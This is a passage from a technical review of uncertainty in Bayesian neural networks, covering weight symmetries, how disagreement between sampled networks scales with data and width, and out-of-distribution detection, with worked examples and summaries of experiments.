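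Ordinary training doesn't reliably find the balanced weights either. In *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023) trained small image classifiers with weight decay, then computed the rescaling that would minimise the sum of squared weights. None of the trained networks had reached that minimum.

### With surplus neurons

When M is larger than M*, splitting becomes possible. Suppose that k of the model's neurons are copies of the same true neuron. Rügamer, building on Kobialka and colleagues, shows that their shares c₁, …, cₖ follow a symmetric Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over positive numbers that sum to 1. Its parameter is

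α = (p + 1)/2

and a larger α makes the shares more equal.

This distribution comes from the amount of weight space around each split, since the likelihood and the prior are both constant across the splits. A neuron has p + 1 weights, and the volume of a thin shell at distance r from the origin in p + 1 dimensions is proportional to rᵖ. A copy with share c lies at a distance proportional to √c, which contributes a factor of c^(p/2). Changing variables from √c to c contributes another factor of c^(−1/2). The product is c^((p−1)/2), or c^(α−1), which is the Dirichlet density for one share.

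Take one true neuron, two model neurons and five inputs. Then α = 3, and each share follows the Beta(3, 3) distribution, whose density is proportional to c²(1 − c)². The share has a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of 0.19. A true weight of 1 appears in each copy as √c, and its mean is

E[√c] = Γ(3.5)Γ(6)/(Γ(3)Γ(6.5)) ≈ 0.69

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. The mean of (√c)² is ½, so the variance is 0.5 − 0.69² ≈ 0.020 and the standard deviation is about 0.14. In 95% of samples the weight lies between 0.38 and 0.92. None of these numbers involves n, so they are the same after a thousand examples or a billion, once the data have determined the function.

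Rügamer's main theorem generalises this calculation. It has three parts:

- A copy of a true neuron ω* has mean μω*, where μ = Γ(α + ½)Γ(kα)/(Γ(α)Γ(kα + ½)), and its second moment is ω*ω*ᵀ/k.
- For fixed M > M*, as n grows, the posterior concentrates on the settings that split the true neurons, but the shares stay random.
- As M grows, with the copies spread evenly over the true neurons, the mean of each weight shrinks as 1/√M and its variance as 1/M.

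The last part might suggest that a wide enough network has no uncertainty left in its weights. But there are also more weights. For a true weight of 1 and five inputs, the theorem gives:

| Copies (k) | Mean of each weight | Standard deviation | Variance summed over the copies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.041 |
| 4 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.070 |

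The sum keeps rising towards about 0.080, so adding neurons spreads the variance over more weights without removing it.

These figures are conditional on which model neurons copy which true neuron, and they describe only a thin region around the settings with the smallest weights. Kobialka and colleagues warn that this kind of local analysis does not determine the full posterior. For example, a surplus neuron might not copy anything. If its outgoing weight is zero, its incoming weights have no effect and keep their prior distribution, with a variance of 1 under the usual prior instead of 0.020. Neurons might also form a cancelling pair, which Rügamer's list of equivalent networks omits. Both kinds of setting have larger weights than necessary, but a fixed Gaussian prior doesn't rule them out.

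### Tests on simulated data

Rügamer checked the theory on data generated by a network with five inputs and five hidden neurons. The training sets had 64 to 16,384 examples, and the fitted networks had 5, 10, 20 or 40 hidden neurons, up to eight times as many as necessary. Each chain started from a separately trained network. Most of the results come from the No-U-Turn Sampler, a form of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that automatically sets the length of each simulated trajectory. These runs kept 1,000 samples from each chain.

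With exactly five neurons, the predictions converged to the true function as n grew and the predictive variance vanished, but the trace of the weight covariance stayed constant. When Rügamer measured the weight variance within a single arrangement of the neurons, it also vanished, so the constant variance came from swapping neurons. The identity from Kobialka and colleagues implies that rescaling should leave some variance even within one arrangement. A narrow prior would make this variance small, which may be why it did not show up.

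When the network had surplus neurons, the shares closely matched the predicted Beta distributions for groups of 2 to 14 copies, and the means and second moments of the weights matched the theorem. Computing a share requires knowing the true neurons, so this check is possible only in simulation.

Rügamer trained a network with 40 neurons on a training set that grew in rounds, as it would if a researcher were collecting labels until the model was certain enough. A measure of uncertainty based on the predictions fell below a preset threshold at round 5. The uncertainty in the weights stayed almost constant, so a researcher who relied on it would have kept collecting labels indefinitely.

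### Why one chain and ten chains disagree

Chains of realistic length rarely switch between arrangements of the neurons. In Rügamer's experiments, the expected number of switches was below one per chain for every width and sample size. The results for stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics were similar.

Rügamer also derives this confinement mathematically for samplers that move in small, smooth steps and treat all neurons alike. The result can't apply to a chain that converges to the whole posterior, because such a chain has to visit every arrangement. The experiments are better evidence of how chains of realistic length behave.

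The starting weights seem to determine which arrangement a network ends up in. In *A Compact Representation for Bayesian Neural Networks By Removing Permutation Symmetry*, Xiao, Liu and Bamler (2023) trained a network with 512 hidden neurons to classify handwritten digits. They also trained copies whose starting weights they shuffled by a known number of swaps. The best match between each trained copy and the original involved almost exactly that number of swaps, even though the networks received the training examples in different orders. Laurent and colleagues similarly found few signs of neurons changing order late in training.

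The measured weight variance therefore depends on how many chains a researcher runs, even though the data and the posterior stay the same. In the two-neuron example, the measured variance of an output weight is 0 with a single chain. With two chains from random starting points, it is 0 if both land in the same arrangement, which happens half the time, and 1 otherwise. With many chains, it is close to 1.

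### Is the leftover variance epistemic?

Rügamer calls the remaining variance "irreducible epistemic uncertainty" and proposes measuring it by adding the trace of the weight covariance to the predictive variance. The reasoning is that the posterior represents what we have learned about the weights from the data, which leave some of the weights undetermined. Measures based only on predictions, including mutual information, are zero in this situation and so don't capture this uncertainty.

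No data can reveal the order of a network's neurons, so uncertainty about that order cannot be epistemic if epistemic uncertainty is by definition reducible. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, argues that this definition is faulty for a separate reason. Suppose that all the training data come from one place, where the labels are coin flips, and that the label at a second place is a fixed but unknown bit. The mutual information about the second label stays at 1 bit however many examples arrive from the first place, but a single observation at the second place reduces it to zero. Young concludes that reducibility cannot define epistemic uncertainty, because whether an uncertainty is reducible depends on what data one can collect.

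That argument allows epistemic uncertainty that more training data do not reduce, but it does not support Rügamer, because the two cases differ. The unknown bit affects what someone would observe at the second place, while swapping two neurons changes nothing that anyone could observe about inputs and outcomes at any place. Young makes this distinction, writing that Rügamer's uncertainty "lives in weight space and does not touch the predictive".

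The argument against calling this weight uncertainty epistemic is that ignorance has to be ignorance of some fact. A person who knows f in the two-neuron example knows everything the model can express about the outcome. The order of the neurons is a matter of labelling, so there is no true order to discover. Even in Rügamer's simulations, where a real network generated the data, renumbering that network's neurons would not have changed the data.

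The weight variance also depends on arbitrary choices. If a modeller measures an input in kilometres instead of metres and adjusts the prior to match, the standard deviation of that input's weight becomes 1,000 times larger while every prediction stays the same. Adding the weight variance to the predictive variance therefore gives a total that depends on the units.

The best argument for Rügamer's position is that some people need the weights themselves. Interpretability researchers, for example, study a network's hidden activity to infer how it computes its answers. Theiss and colleagues show that this can mislead by building networks that compute exactly the same function but whose hidden layers have nearly uncorrelated patterns of similarity between inputs. Someone who wants to know which internal representation training will produce is therefore uncertain about something real. However,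 this uncertainty is about the result of a training run, not the process that generated the data, and it disappears once someone inspects the trained network.

So the objection seems right for anyone who wants to know how far to trust a prediction. The weight variance that remains once the function is known is a real property of the posterior, but a large value is no reason to collect more data.

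### Removing the symmetry before measuring

Several methods try to make weight variance meaningful by choosing one version of each network before comparing samples. The most common method, alignment, takes one network as a reference and reorders the neurons of the others to match it as closely as possible.

Xiao and colleagues tested how much this helps. They drew 1,000 samples with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo from the posterior of their digit classifier, computed the mean and variance of every weight, and drew new networks from independent Gaussians with those means and variances. They repeated this after aligning the samples, and ran the same test on a deep ensemble of five networks.

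| | Original samples | Gaussian without alignment | Gaussian after alignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.4% | 11.1% | 82.3% |
| Deep ensemble | 98.7% | 52.3% | 97.7% |

Without alignment, networks built from the weight means and variances of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples were barely better than guessing among ten digits. Alignment recovered most, but not all, of the accuracy. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the matching algorithm may work poorly between networks with different losses. Another likely reason is that independent Gaussians cannot represent the relationships between weights that rescaling and splitting create.

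Reordering the copies can reduce the variance from splitting but can't remove it. In the example with Beta(3, 3) shares, if we always list the copy with the larger share first, the standard deviation of the first copy's share falls from 0.19 to 0.11. To remove the variance, we would have to recognise the copies and merge them.

Theiss and colleagues provide a quantity that does this. For each ReLU neuron, they multiply the length of its incoming weight vector, including any bias, by its outgoing weight. They then add up these products over all the neurons that switch on or off along the same boundary in input space. Swapping neurons doesn't change the sum. Neither does rescaling, which cancels within each product, or splitting, because the shares sum to 1. The variance of this sum is therefore zero once the data have determined the function. With finite data, though, the boundaries differ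 slightly from sample to sample, so a researcher would have to decide which neurons count as copies.

Other methods change the model or the approximation instead of the samples. *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2024) proposes holding some weights constant so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable, which leaves one of the equivalent peaks. In *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024) instead make the approximating distribution cover all the arrangements of the neurons. They report that this fits the posterior better and predicts better than a single-peaked approximation.

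Aligned weights are useful when the weights themselves are of interest. Xiao and colleagues used the aligned variances to prune networks, removing the weights with the largest variance first. Pruning worked best when they combined the ensemble's means with the variances from Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Many of those variances were close to the prior's value of 1 even after alignment. They interpret this as a sign that the network does not need those weights. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes aligning networks from different random seeds before using their weights to recover how the training data drifted over time. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) uses alignment to prepare networks for a model that generates new weights.

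Rügamer tried corrections of this kind on two other problems. One was continual learning, in which a network learns a second task without forgetting the first. Elastic weight consolidation tries to prevent forgetting by penalising changes to weights that seemed important for the first task. In a network with 20 neurons where five would have been enough, the usual estimate inflated the importance of groups of copies about sevenfold. Correcting it lowered the error on the second task by about 0.125, at penalty strengths from 1 to 100. But the correction weakens the penalty, which would help on the second task anyway, and the comparison covers only that task, so it doesn't show whether the corrected network forgot more of the first.

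The other task was checking whether chains had converged. Splitting adds variance between chains, which can keep R̂ for the weights high. The correction subtracted this added variance, and the corrected diagnostic tracked convergence better.

Removing symmetries can also change how approximate methods compare. Laurent and colleagues trained 1,000 networks with 11 million weights each on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, and measured how far the weights produced by various methods were from those of the 1,000 networks. A combination of ten mean-field approximations was about ten times as far away as a combination of ten Laplace approximations before they removed the symmetries, but only 1.3 times as far afterwards.

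Symmetry explains only part of the weight variance in the same collection. Laurent and colleagues found clear disagreement between pairs of networks on the test images, and no sign that any two had learned nearly the same function. If the networks had differed only by swapping, rescaling and splitting, their predictions would have been identical. In networks of this size, weight variance includes both differences that affect predictions and differences that don't, and the total doesn't show how much there is of each.

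## How fast does disagreement fall in trained networks?

In most experiments, disagreement between trained networks appears to fall roughly as a power of the training set size, n. The exponent varies with the method that produces the samples, and in some settings disagreement stays flat or rises. Larger networks often disagree less than smaller ones, which many researchers did not expect.

### Measuring the decline

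Rosso and colleagues made the widest set of measurements. They trained networks on increasing portions of a data set, averaged the mutual information over a fixed test set, and fitted a power law n^γ to the averages. The theoretical rate of 1/n corresponds to γ = −1, at which quadrupling the data would cut disagreement to a quarter. With γ = −0.5, it would only halve it.

Most of the networks were image classifiers, either convolutional networks (ResNets and WideResNets) or vision transformers. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the networks were usually trained on 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the images. For dropout with ResNets, each point is an average over ten runs with different subsets and starting weights.

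| Network and data | Source of the samples | Training set sizes | Disagreement as n grows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNets and WideResNets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Dropout | 12,500 to 50,000 | Falls |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | Deep ensembles of 5 or 10 | 12,500 to 50,000 | Falls |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet at 32 × 32 pixels | MCMC on the first one or two layers | Four subsets | Falls |
| Small transformer, modular addition | Dropout | 5% to 90% of the data | Falls, with a slight rise at the end |
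| Small network, two-class toy data | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 100 to 1,000,000 | Falls |
| ResNets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | Dropout after sharpness-aware training | Increasing subsets | Rises |
| Phi-2 language model, fine-tuned | Laplace approximation | Increasing subsets | Flat |

In a poster on the same work, Rosso and colleagues report that disagreement fell fastest in deep ensembles. With dropout on CIFAR-100, it fell more slowly than the average entropy of the individual predictions, which is supposed to measure noise. In the textbook account, more data removes epistemic uncertainty but not noise. Rosso and colleagues conclude that even large data sets typically leave some epistemic uncertainty, and that the exponents "vary unpredictably with design choices".

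The evidence for a power law is much stronger on the toy data than on CIFAR. The toy network had two hidden layers of 32 units, and its training sets covered a 10,000-fold range of sizes. A straight line fitted on logarithmic axes to the sets of up to a few thousand examples gave a good prediction of the disagreement at a million examples. The four CIFAR subsets covered only a fourfold range, over which many smooth curves look straight on such axes.

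Rosso and colleagues found a clear 1/n rate when they replaced a network with its linear approximation around the trained weights and used a Laplace approximation. With 5 to 500 examples of the same toy problem, the exponent approached −1 for every prior they tried. But in a linearised network each example adds a fixed kind of curvature, as in linear regression, so this result confirms the arithmetic and provides little evidence about how real networks behave.

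### Mutual information is not variance

All of these measurements, except those from the linearised network and one extrapolation exercise, are of mutual information, not predictive variance. In a two-class problem, the ratio between the two depends on the networks' confidence. Let p be the averaged probability of one class and V the variance across samples of the log-odds, ln(q/(1 − q)), where q is a single network's probability of that class. When V is small, mutual information is approximately proportional to p(1 − p)V, and the variance of the probabilities is approximately p²(1 − p)²V.

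Suppose more data raise p from 0.9 to 0.99 but leave V, the variance of the networks' log-odds, unchanged. Mutual information then falls to about a ninth of its former value, and the variance of the probabilities falls to about an eightieth. An exponent for one measure therefore can't be used as the exponent for another.

For regression, Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026) measured predictive variance itself in *A Posterior-Predictive Variance Decomposition for Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*. They trained networks to forecast wind power in Great Britain from the previous 24 hours of output, using ten random subsets of between about 2,400 and 23,700 examples. They took samples using a deep ensemble, variational inference and a relative of dropout that switches off individual weights. For all three methods, predictive variance fell steadily as the training set grew, then levelled off.

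The estimated noise also fell, although extra data can't make the wind less random. Chen and colleagues attribute this to underfitting, which led the networks' noise estimates to include some epistemic uncertainty when there were few examples. If so, predictive variance was too small at low n, and its measured decline was slower than the decline in epistemic uncertainty.

Each ensemble member passed through its training set 15 times, whatever the size of the set. With batches of 128, that is about 280 weight updates on the smallest subset and 2,800 on the largest. The standard ResNet runs of Rosso and colleagues also used a fixed number of passes. In both studies, the networks with more data therefore also had more training, and the measured decline combines the effects of both. Training length matters in at least the modular addition task, where a clear power law appeared only after very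 long training.

### Low disagreement from very little data

The decline can reverse when data are scarce. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, trained ensembles of ten ResNet-18 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. Disagreement, measured by mutual information, fell as the training set grew beyond about 1,000 images, but below that size it rose with more data. In the large-data runs, disagreement was clearly higher on images that the ensemble got wrong, while in the small-data runs it was about the same for right and wrong answers.

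They then varied both the number of neurons and the number of training images, using networks with two fully connected hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, larger networks needed more images to reach peak disagreement. Disagreement was low for large networks trained on few images, a region Fellaji and Pennerath call the hole. The hole appeared with both deep ensembles and dropout. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that is much easier to learn, disagreement fell as the number of training images grew, at every network size.

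Under an exact posterior, mutual information, like variance, cannot rise as training data are added, on average over the data that the prior predicts. If mutual information does rise, either the samples do not follow the posterior or the data are unlike what the prior predicts.

Fellaji and Pennerath do not determine the cause. The networks may all have made similarly vague predictions. If every network gives each of ten classes a probability near 10%, mutual information is close to zero, even though the networks have learned almost nothing. Short training could produce such predictions. With a fixed number of passes through the data, a network trained on 500 images receives about a hundredth as many updates as one trained on 50,000. An experiment that held the number of updates constant would test this explanation.

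*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) reports a curve of similar shape for networks' errors, measured against exact probabilities. Epistemic error was low on the smallest training sets, jumped at roughly 2,000 to 10,000 examples, and then declined as a power law. The paper attributes this shape to networks overfitting small data sets and becoming overconfident. The two curves may have different causes, because that explanation would not account for low disagreement. Confident networks that give conflicting answers have high mutual information.

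### Do larger networks disagree less?

Fellaji and Pennerath found that disagreement on MNIST decreased as the number of weights grew, at every training set size. They had expected it to increase, since a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

Bayesian theory does not imply this expectation, though it is a natural one. Suppose that a prediction is the sum of d weights, each with a Gaussian prior of variance 1/d, and that the noise variance is 1. The sum has a prior variance of 1 and, after n observations, a posterior variance of 1/(1 + n), whatever d is. Extra weights don't change the predictive variance here, but they can increase it under other priors, so the direction of the effect depends on how the prior changes with the size of the network.

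*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for the decrease. It starts with a large ensemble divided into groups of M networks, with predictions averaged within each group. As M grows, every group's average approaches the same limit, so the disagreement between groups goes to zero.

Kirsch trained 24 image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and split them into groups, ranging from 24 groups of one to two groups of 12. Mutual information between the groups shrank as the groups grew. The expected size of this fall can be estimated from variances. If single networks have a predictive variance of σ², averages of 12 have a variance of σ²/12. Comparing two groups instead of 24 lowers the estimate further because of small-sample bias. Together, these effects should produce a 23-fold fall.

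But every split uses the same 24 networks, so nothing has been learned from one split to the next. Disagreement has shifted from between the groups to within them, and in Kirsch's decomposition the two parts still add up to the original total. The disagreement between group averages is therefore only the Monte Carlo error of the average prediction.

The conjecture is that a single wide network already behaves like an ensemble. Its layers add up the contributions of many units, and if groups of units act like separate small networks, the output is an average over them. The wide networks in an ensemble would then disagree little, because this averaging would already have removed most of the variation between them.

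Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on MNIST, starting with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units and widening them by up to 128 times. Mutual information fell with width, while accuracy stayed about the same. The only exact figures he gives are for the gap in mean mutual information between pictures of clothing and the digits. This gap fell from 0.188 at the original width to 0.099 at 32 times the width, and was still 0.100 at 128 times. These figures do not fit a simple averaging account, in which a network 128 times as wide averages 128 times as many independent parts, because the gap should then have become very small.

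In a second experiment, Kirsch tried to recover the hidden ensemble by selecting ten overlapping subsets of the weights from one network of 64 times the original width. Each subset could still classify digits, and the ten sub-networks disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of that width. However, some of this disagreement may come from the selection procedure, which rewarded subsets for being different. Disagreement among the separately trained networks had also already fallen because they were so wide, so the comparison doesn't show that the disagreement lost through widening can be recovered.

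Kirsch also removed the step in pretrained image classifiers that averages over regions of the picture, and treated the regions as ensemble members. This improved the ranking of predictions by accuracy for several networks but increased the calibration error. He says the evidence is consistent with implicit ensembling but does not prove the mechanism.

He links the idea to a theory of infinitely wide networks, in which he says all random starting points lead to the same trained function. This is true only if the networks start from the same function. With the usual scaling of the starting weights, infinitely wide networks start as different random functions. Training removes their differences at the training points but leaves some elsewhere, so infinite width alone doesn't eliminate disagreement.

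Later measurements support a slow decline with size in some settings. For vision transformers with dropout, Rosso and colleagues found slopes between 0 and −0.2 against the number of weights. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) found exponents of about −0.08 to −0.20. At these rates, ten times as many weights reduce disagreement by less than 40%.

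In four ResNets with 11.7 to 60.2 million weights, by contrast, Rosso and colleagues found that disagreement rose with size when they sampled with IVON, a form of variational inference, but not when they used dropout. The two methods can't both represent the posterior accurately. The scale of the IVON samples is also doubtful. The listed settings include an effective sample size of 1,281,167, the number of images in ImageNet, although these networks were trained on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. If the runs used that number, the weight variances were about 26 times too small. This would not obviously explain the rise with size, since the setting was the same for every network.

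### Which causes can the experiments separate?

Disagreement may fall slowly only because there are too few data for the size of the model. In the earlier model, whose inputs fall into d categories with one weight each, the predictive variance is 1/(1 + n/d). If the full data set has one example per weight, the variance is 0.80, 0.67, 0.57 and 0.50 at a quarter, a half, three quarters and all of the data. A power law with an exponent of −0.33 passes within about 3% of all four points, so a researcher might conclude that disagreement falls as n^(−1/3), when the rate actually approaches 1/n as n grows. Extending the fitted power law to 100 times as much data gives a variance of 0.11, while the true value is 0.0099.

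This matters for the claim that large data sets leave substantial uncertainty, because much of the evidence comes from ranges as narrow as this one. Extending the range would show whether the curve steepens. Results from Rosso and colleagues hint that it does. For a vision transformer on 250,000 to 1.2 million small ImageNet pictures, they show the results a second time without the smallest subset to bring out the decline at large n, which suggests that one straight line did not fit all the points. The moving peak that Fellaji and Pennerath found also indicates that the amount of data relative to network size matters. But a shortage of data can't explain the hole by itself, since the variance in the category model is always highest when n is smallest.

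The effect of the approximation is easier to isolate. A given network, prior and data set have one posterior and so one correct rate of decline. When deep ensembles and other methods give different exponents for the same kind of network on the same images, at least some of those exponents reflect the approximation rather than the posterior. The comparison does not show which method is closest to the correct rate. The MCMC runs cannot show this either, because they sampled only the first one or two layers and kept the other weights at a trained solution. With dropout at a fixed rate, the variance need not shrink as n grows, so any measured decline must come from changes in the fitted weights.

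The optimizer also has a clear effect. Sharpness-aware minimisation is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when they are slightly perturbed. Rosso and colleagues found that with this method and dropout at a rate of 0.5, disagreement in ResNets rose as the training set grew, whereas it fell with ordinary training. The exact posterior depends on the model, the prior and the data, not the optimizer, so at least one of these trends must differ from the posterior's. Rosso and colleagues suggest that the method leads to broad regions of weight space that contain a greater variety of functions. It may also have made the networks less confident, which would raise mutual information even if their log-odds varied no more than before. Because the paper reports the rise only for dropout, we don't know whether separately trained networks would show it.

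Other changes to the optimizer are harder to interpret. One vision transformer was trained for 200 passes over the data with a falling learning rate, and another with the same architecture was trained for 1,000 passes with a constant learning rate. Their uncertainty curves looked different, but the comparison doesn't show whether the schedule or the extra training caused the difference.

The experiments isolate the effect of pretraining least well. Rosso and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-2, a language model, to recognise duplicate questions and to answer multiple-choice science questions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, and applied a Laplace approximation only to those matrices. Disagreement was flat across all subsets of the fine-tuning data, with an exponent of about zero. Their explanation is that the model had already learned from so much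 text that a few thousand more examples made little difference.

That is plausible, but a narrow prior would give the same result. In the one-weight model with a prior variance of 0.0001, going from 100 examples to 1,000 lowers the posterior variance by only 8%, without any pretraining. Which weights are trained could matter too, since frozen weights add nothing to the spread at any n. In line with this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that language models disagree less the more of their training they share before separating. To isolate the effect of pretraining, researchers would have to fine-tune several independently pretrained models, vary how much text each had seen, and keep the prior and the approximation fixed.

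## What does the spread show on inputs unlike the training data?

Most of those experiments measured disagreement on test inputs that resembled the training data. On unfamiliar inputs, the spread can depend more on the prior than on the data. Training examples narrow the posterior only in directions that affect predictions on the training inputs, and in every other direction the posterior stays as wide as the prior the modeller chose.

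### A feature that was always zero

Add a second input to the one-weight model:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + noise

The noise has variance 1, and the weights have independent Gaussian priors with variance 1 for w₁ and τ² for w₂. In all n training examples, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0. The value of w₂ then has no effect on the likelihood, so its posterior equals its prior for every n. The predictive variance is

x₁²/(1 + n) + τ²x₂²

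For a test input with x₂ = 3, the second term is nine times the prior variance. The term equals 9 if the prior standard deviation is 1, and 0.0009 if it is 0.01.

| Training examples (n) | Predictive variance at x₂ = 0 | At x₂ = 3, with τ = 1 | At x₂ = 3, with τ = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | 1.0009 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 0.1009 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 9.01 | 0.0109 |

This variance reflects real ignorance, unlike the uncertainty about neuron order that Rügamer studied, since no input could reveal that order. If τ = 1 and w₁ is known, a single example with x₂ = 3 reduces the added variance from 9 to 0.9. If τ = 0.01, the same example barely changes the variance, because the prior gives a large w₂ almost no probability.

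The modeller, however, sets the size of this variance by choosing the prior. The training data have the same probability under every value of τ, so they can't correct a bad choice, and neither can held-out data in which x₂ is also zero. A modeller who uses one τ for all the weights can estimate it from the other weights, but this assumes that x₂ matters about as much as the other features.

Neural networks have many such directions. A Gaussian approximation to the posterior keeps the prior's covariance wherever the likelihood is flat, which Kobialka and colleagues call "prior conformity". *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) derives the same result. Moving the weights in some of these directions doesn't change the prediction on any input, but moving them in others changes the predictions on new inputs.

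### Dead pixels

The HMC networks that did well on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs did badly on corrupted ones. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced this to directions in the weights that the training data don't constrain. (Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs.) Their simplest example is MNIST, where some pixels near the edge are black in every training image. The first-layer weights attached to these "dead pixels" keep their prior distribution, while ordinary training with weight decay pushes them to zero. If noise makes these pixels nonzero at test time, it has little effect on a conventionally trained network, but each sampled network multiplies it by random weights. The same problem arises whenever the training inputs satisfy a linear relation, for example if two features are always equal.

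In a linear model, this increases the spread of the predictions without changing their average, because w₂ has a mean of zero. In a nonlinear network, the average can change too. If the second term in the example were ReLU(w₂x₂), with τ = 1 and x₂ = 3, its average over the posterior would be 3/√(2π), or about 1.2, instead of 0.

On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the HMC average was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for a conventionally trained network. Izmailov and colleagues also trained a smaller network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on MNIST:

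| Method | Clean | Gaussian noise | Brightness | Motion blur | Stripe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conventional training | 98.5% | 70.6% | 50.6% | 86.7% | 34.1% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 97.9% | 62.5% | 68.9% | 82.2% | 47.7% |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 98.2% | 43.2% | 22.3% | 82.1% | 34.8% |

Mean-field inference approximates the posterior less faithfully than HMC, yet it was more accurate on noisy and brightened images. Its independent Gaussians often can't keep the prior's full variance in a direction that combines several weights, so its samples lack part of the variance that makes the HMC average less accurate.

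Further tests support this explanation. The sampled first-layer weights closely matched the prior along directions in which the training images hardly varied. Noise along the 50 lowest-variance directions hurt the HMC average much more than the conventional network, while noise along the 50 highest-variance directions affected both about equally. A very small training set has more directions without variation, and with 50 training images HMC reached 53.4% accuracy against 66.4% for conventional training, while with 1,000 images the two were level.

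These results measure accuracy, so they don't establish whether a wide spread on a strange image is appropriate. Izmailov and colleagues argue that a corrupted image is often still easy to recognise, so a good uncertainty estimate shouldn't be high for it. They are right if the new pixel values are irrelevant to the label, but training images in which those pixels never change don't let us check this.

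### Does exact inference detect unfamiliar inputs?

A large spread on inputs unlike the training data could serve as a warning. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, showed that a wide prior doesn't guarantee one, even with exact inference. Suppose a model contains only two hypotheses, which disagree on every input. Enough data from a small region will rule one out, and the spread then vanishes everywhere.

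To exclude errors from approximate sampling, they studied infinitely wide networks, whose posterior has a formula. With suitable random weights, such a network is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions whose values at any set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A kernel, k(x, x′), gives the covariance between the values at two inputs. After one noise-free observation at x′, the variance at x is

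k(x, x) − k(x, x′)²/k(x′, x′)

The RBF kernel is exp(−r²/2ℓ²), where r is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length scale. The variance is then 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²). With ℓ = 1, it rises from 0 at the observation to 0.63 at a distance of 1 and more than 0.999 at a distance of 3. This is how people usually expect epistemic uncertainty to behave. But with ℓ = 10, the variance at a distance of 3 is only 0.09, so the prior's length scale determines which inputs count as far away.

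Unlike the RBF kernel, the kernel of a wide ReLU network has a prior variance that changes from input to input, and D'Angelo and Henning found no sign that its covariances measure distance. In a regression on two clusters of points, disagreement among posterior samples did not follow the density of the data. Finite networks sampled with HMC gave similar patterns, which suggests that infinite width was not the cause. Networks with cosine units behaved much like the RBF kernel. In another test, the same network fitted the data well under two different weight priors, but its uncertainty away from the data differed greatly between them.

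Their image example is weaker evidence. In it, a network trained on pairs of MNIST digits assigns much higher uncertainty to a digit than to a picture of clothing. But they chose the digit with the highest uncertainty and the piece of clothing with the lowest, so the comparison doesn't show what is typical.

D'Angelo and Henning also point out that low disagreement far from the data can be justified. If a curve repeats, we can learn about the rest of it from one stretch. On data from a periodic curve, a prior restricted to periodic functions gave a test error of 0.014, against 0.029 for the RBF kernel. But the periodic prior's uncertainty did not reflect where the data lay, which made it useless for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

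### Can more data make detection worse?

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports these doubts. *Understanding the Trade-offs in Accuracy and Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that ReLU networks sampled with HMC became overconfident away from the training data as they got wider.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, that a classifier's uncertainty is about which of its known labels applies, not whether the input belongs to any of them. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "cat" if the picture shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. And with unlimited training data, the posterior collapses, so epistemic uncertainty vanishes even though unfamiliar inputs still exist.

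In one experiment, a last-layer Laplace approximation classified aeroplanes, dogs and trucks using features from a network trained on ImageNet. As the training set grew, its detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse and approached that of a single network.

Disagreement could still help detect unfamiliar inputs after the collapse, because detection depends on how inputs rank. In the one-weight model, predictive variance at x = 3 is nine times that at x = 1 for every n, so ranking by predictive variance always separates the two inputs. Total variance, which includes noise, is five times as high at x = 3 when n = 0 but only 8% higher when n = 99. Li and colleagues plot the highest class probability in the averaged prediction, a score that also mixes disagreement with noise. If they also used this score for detection, their result shows that the Bayesian advantage fades for scores that mix the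 two, but not that ranking by disagreement gets worse.

Bayesian scores seem to detect unfamiliar inputs better than single-network scores when training data are scarce. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) reports this advantage on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with 5,000 or fewer training images.

*probly* (2026), which describes software for uncertainty estimation, calls detecting unfamiliar inputs a standard task that serves mostly as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. The usual score is the AUROC, the probability that a random unfamiliar input receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. In the paper's ImageNet comparison, the best methods came from more than one family. But AUROC measures only how inputs are ranked. If every familiar input had x₂ = 0 and every unfamiliar one x₂ = 3, the priors with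 τ = 1 and τ = 0.01 would both give a perfect AUROC of 1, although their added variances differ by a factor of 10,000.

### Priors on functions

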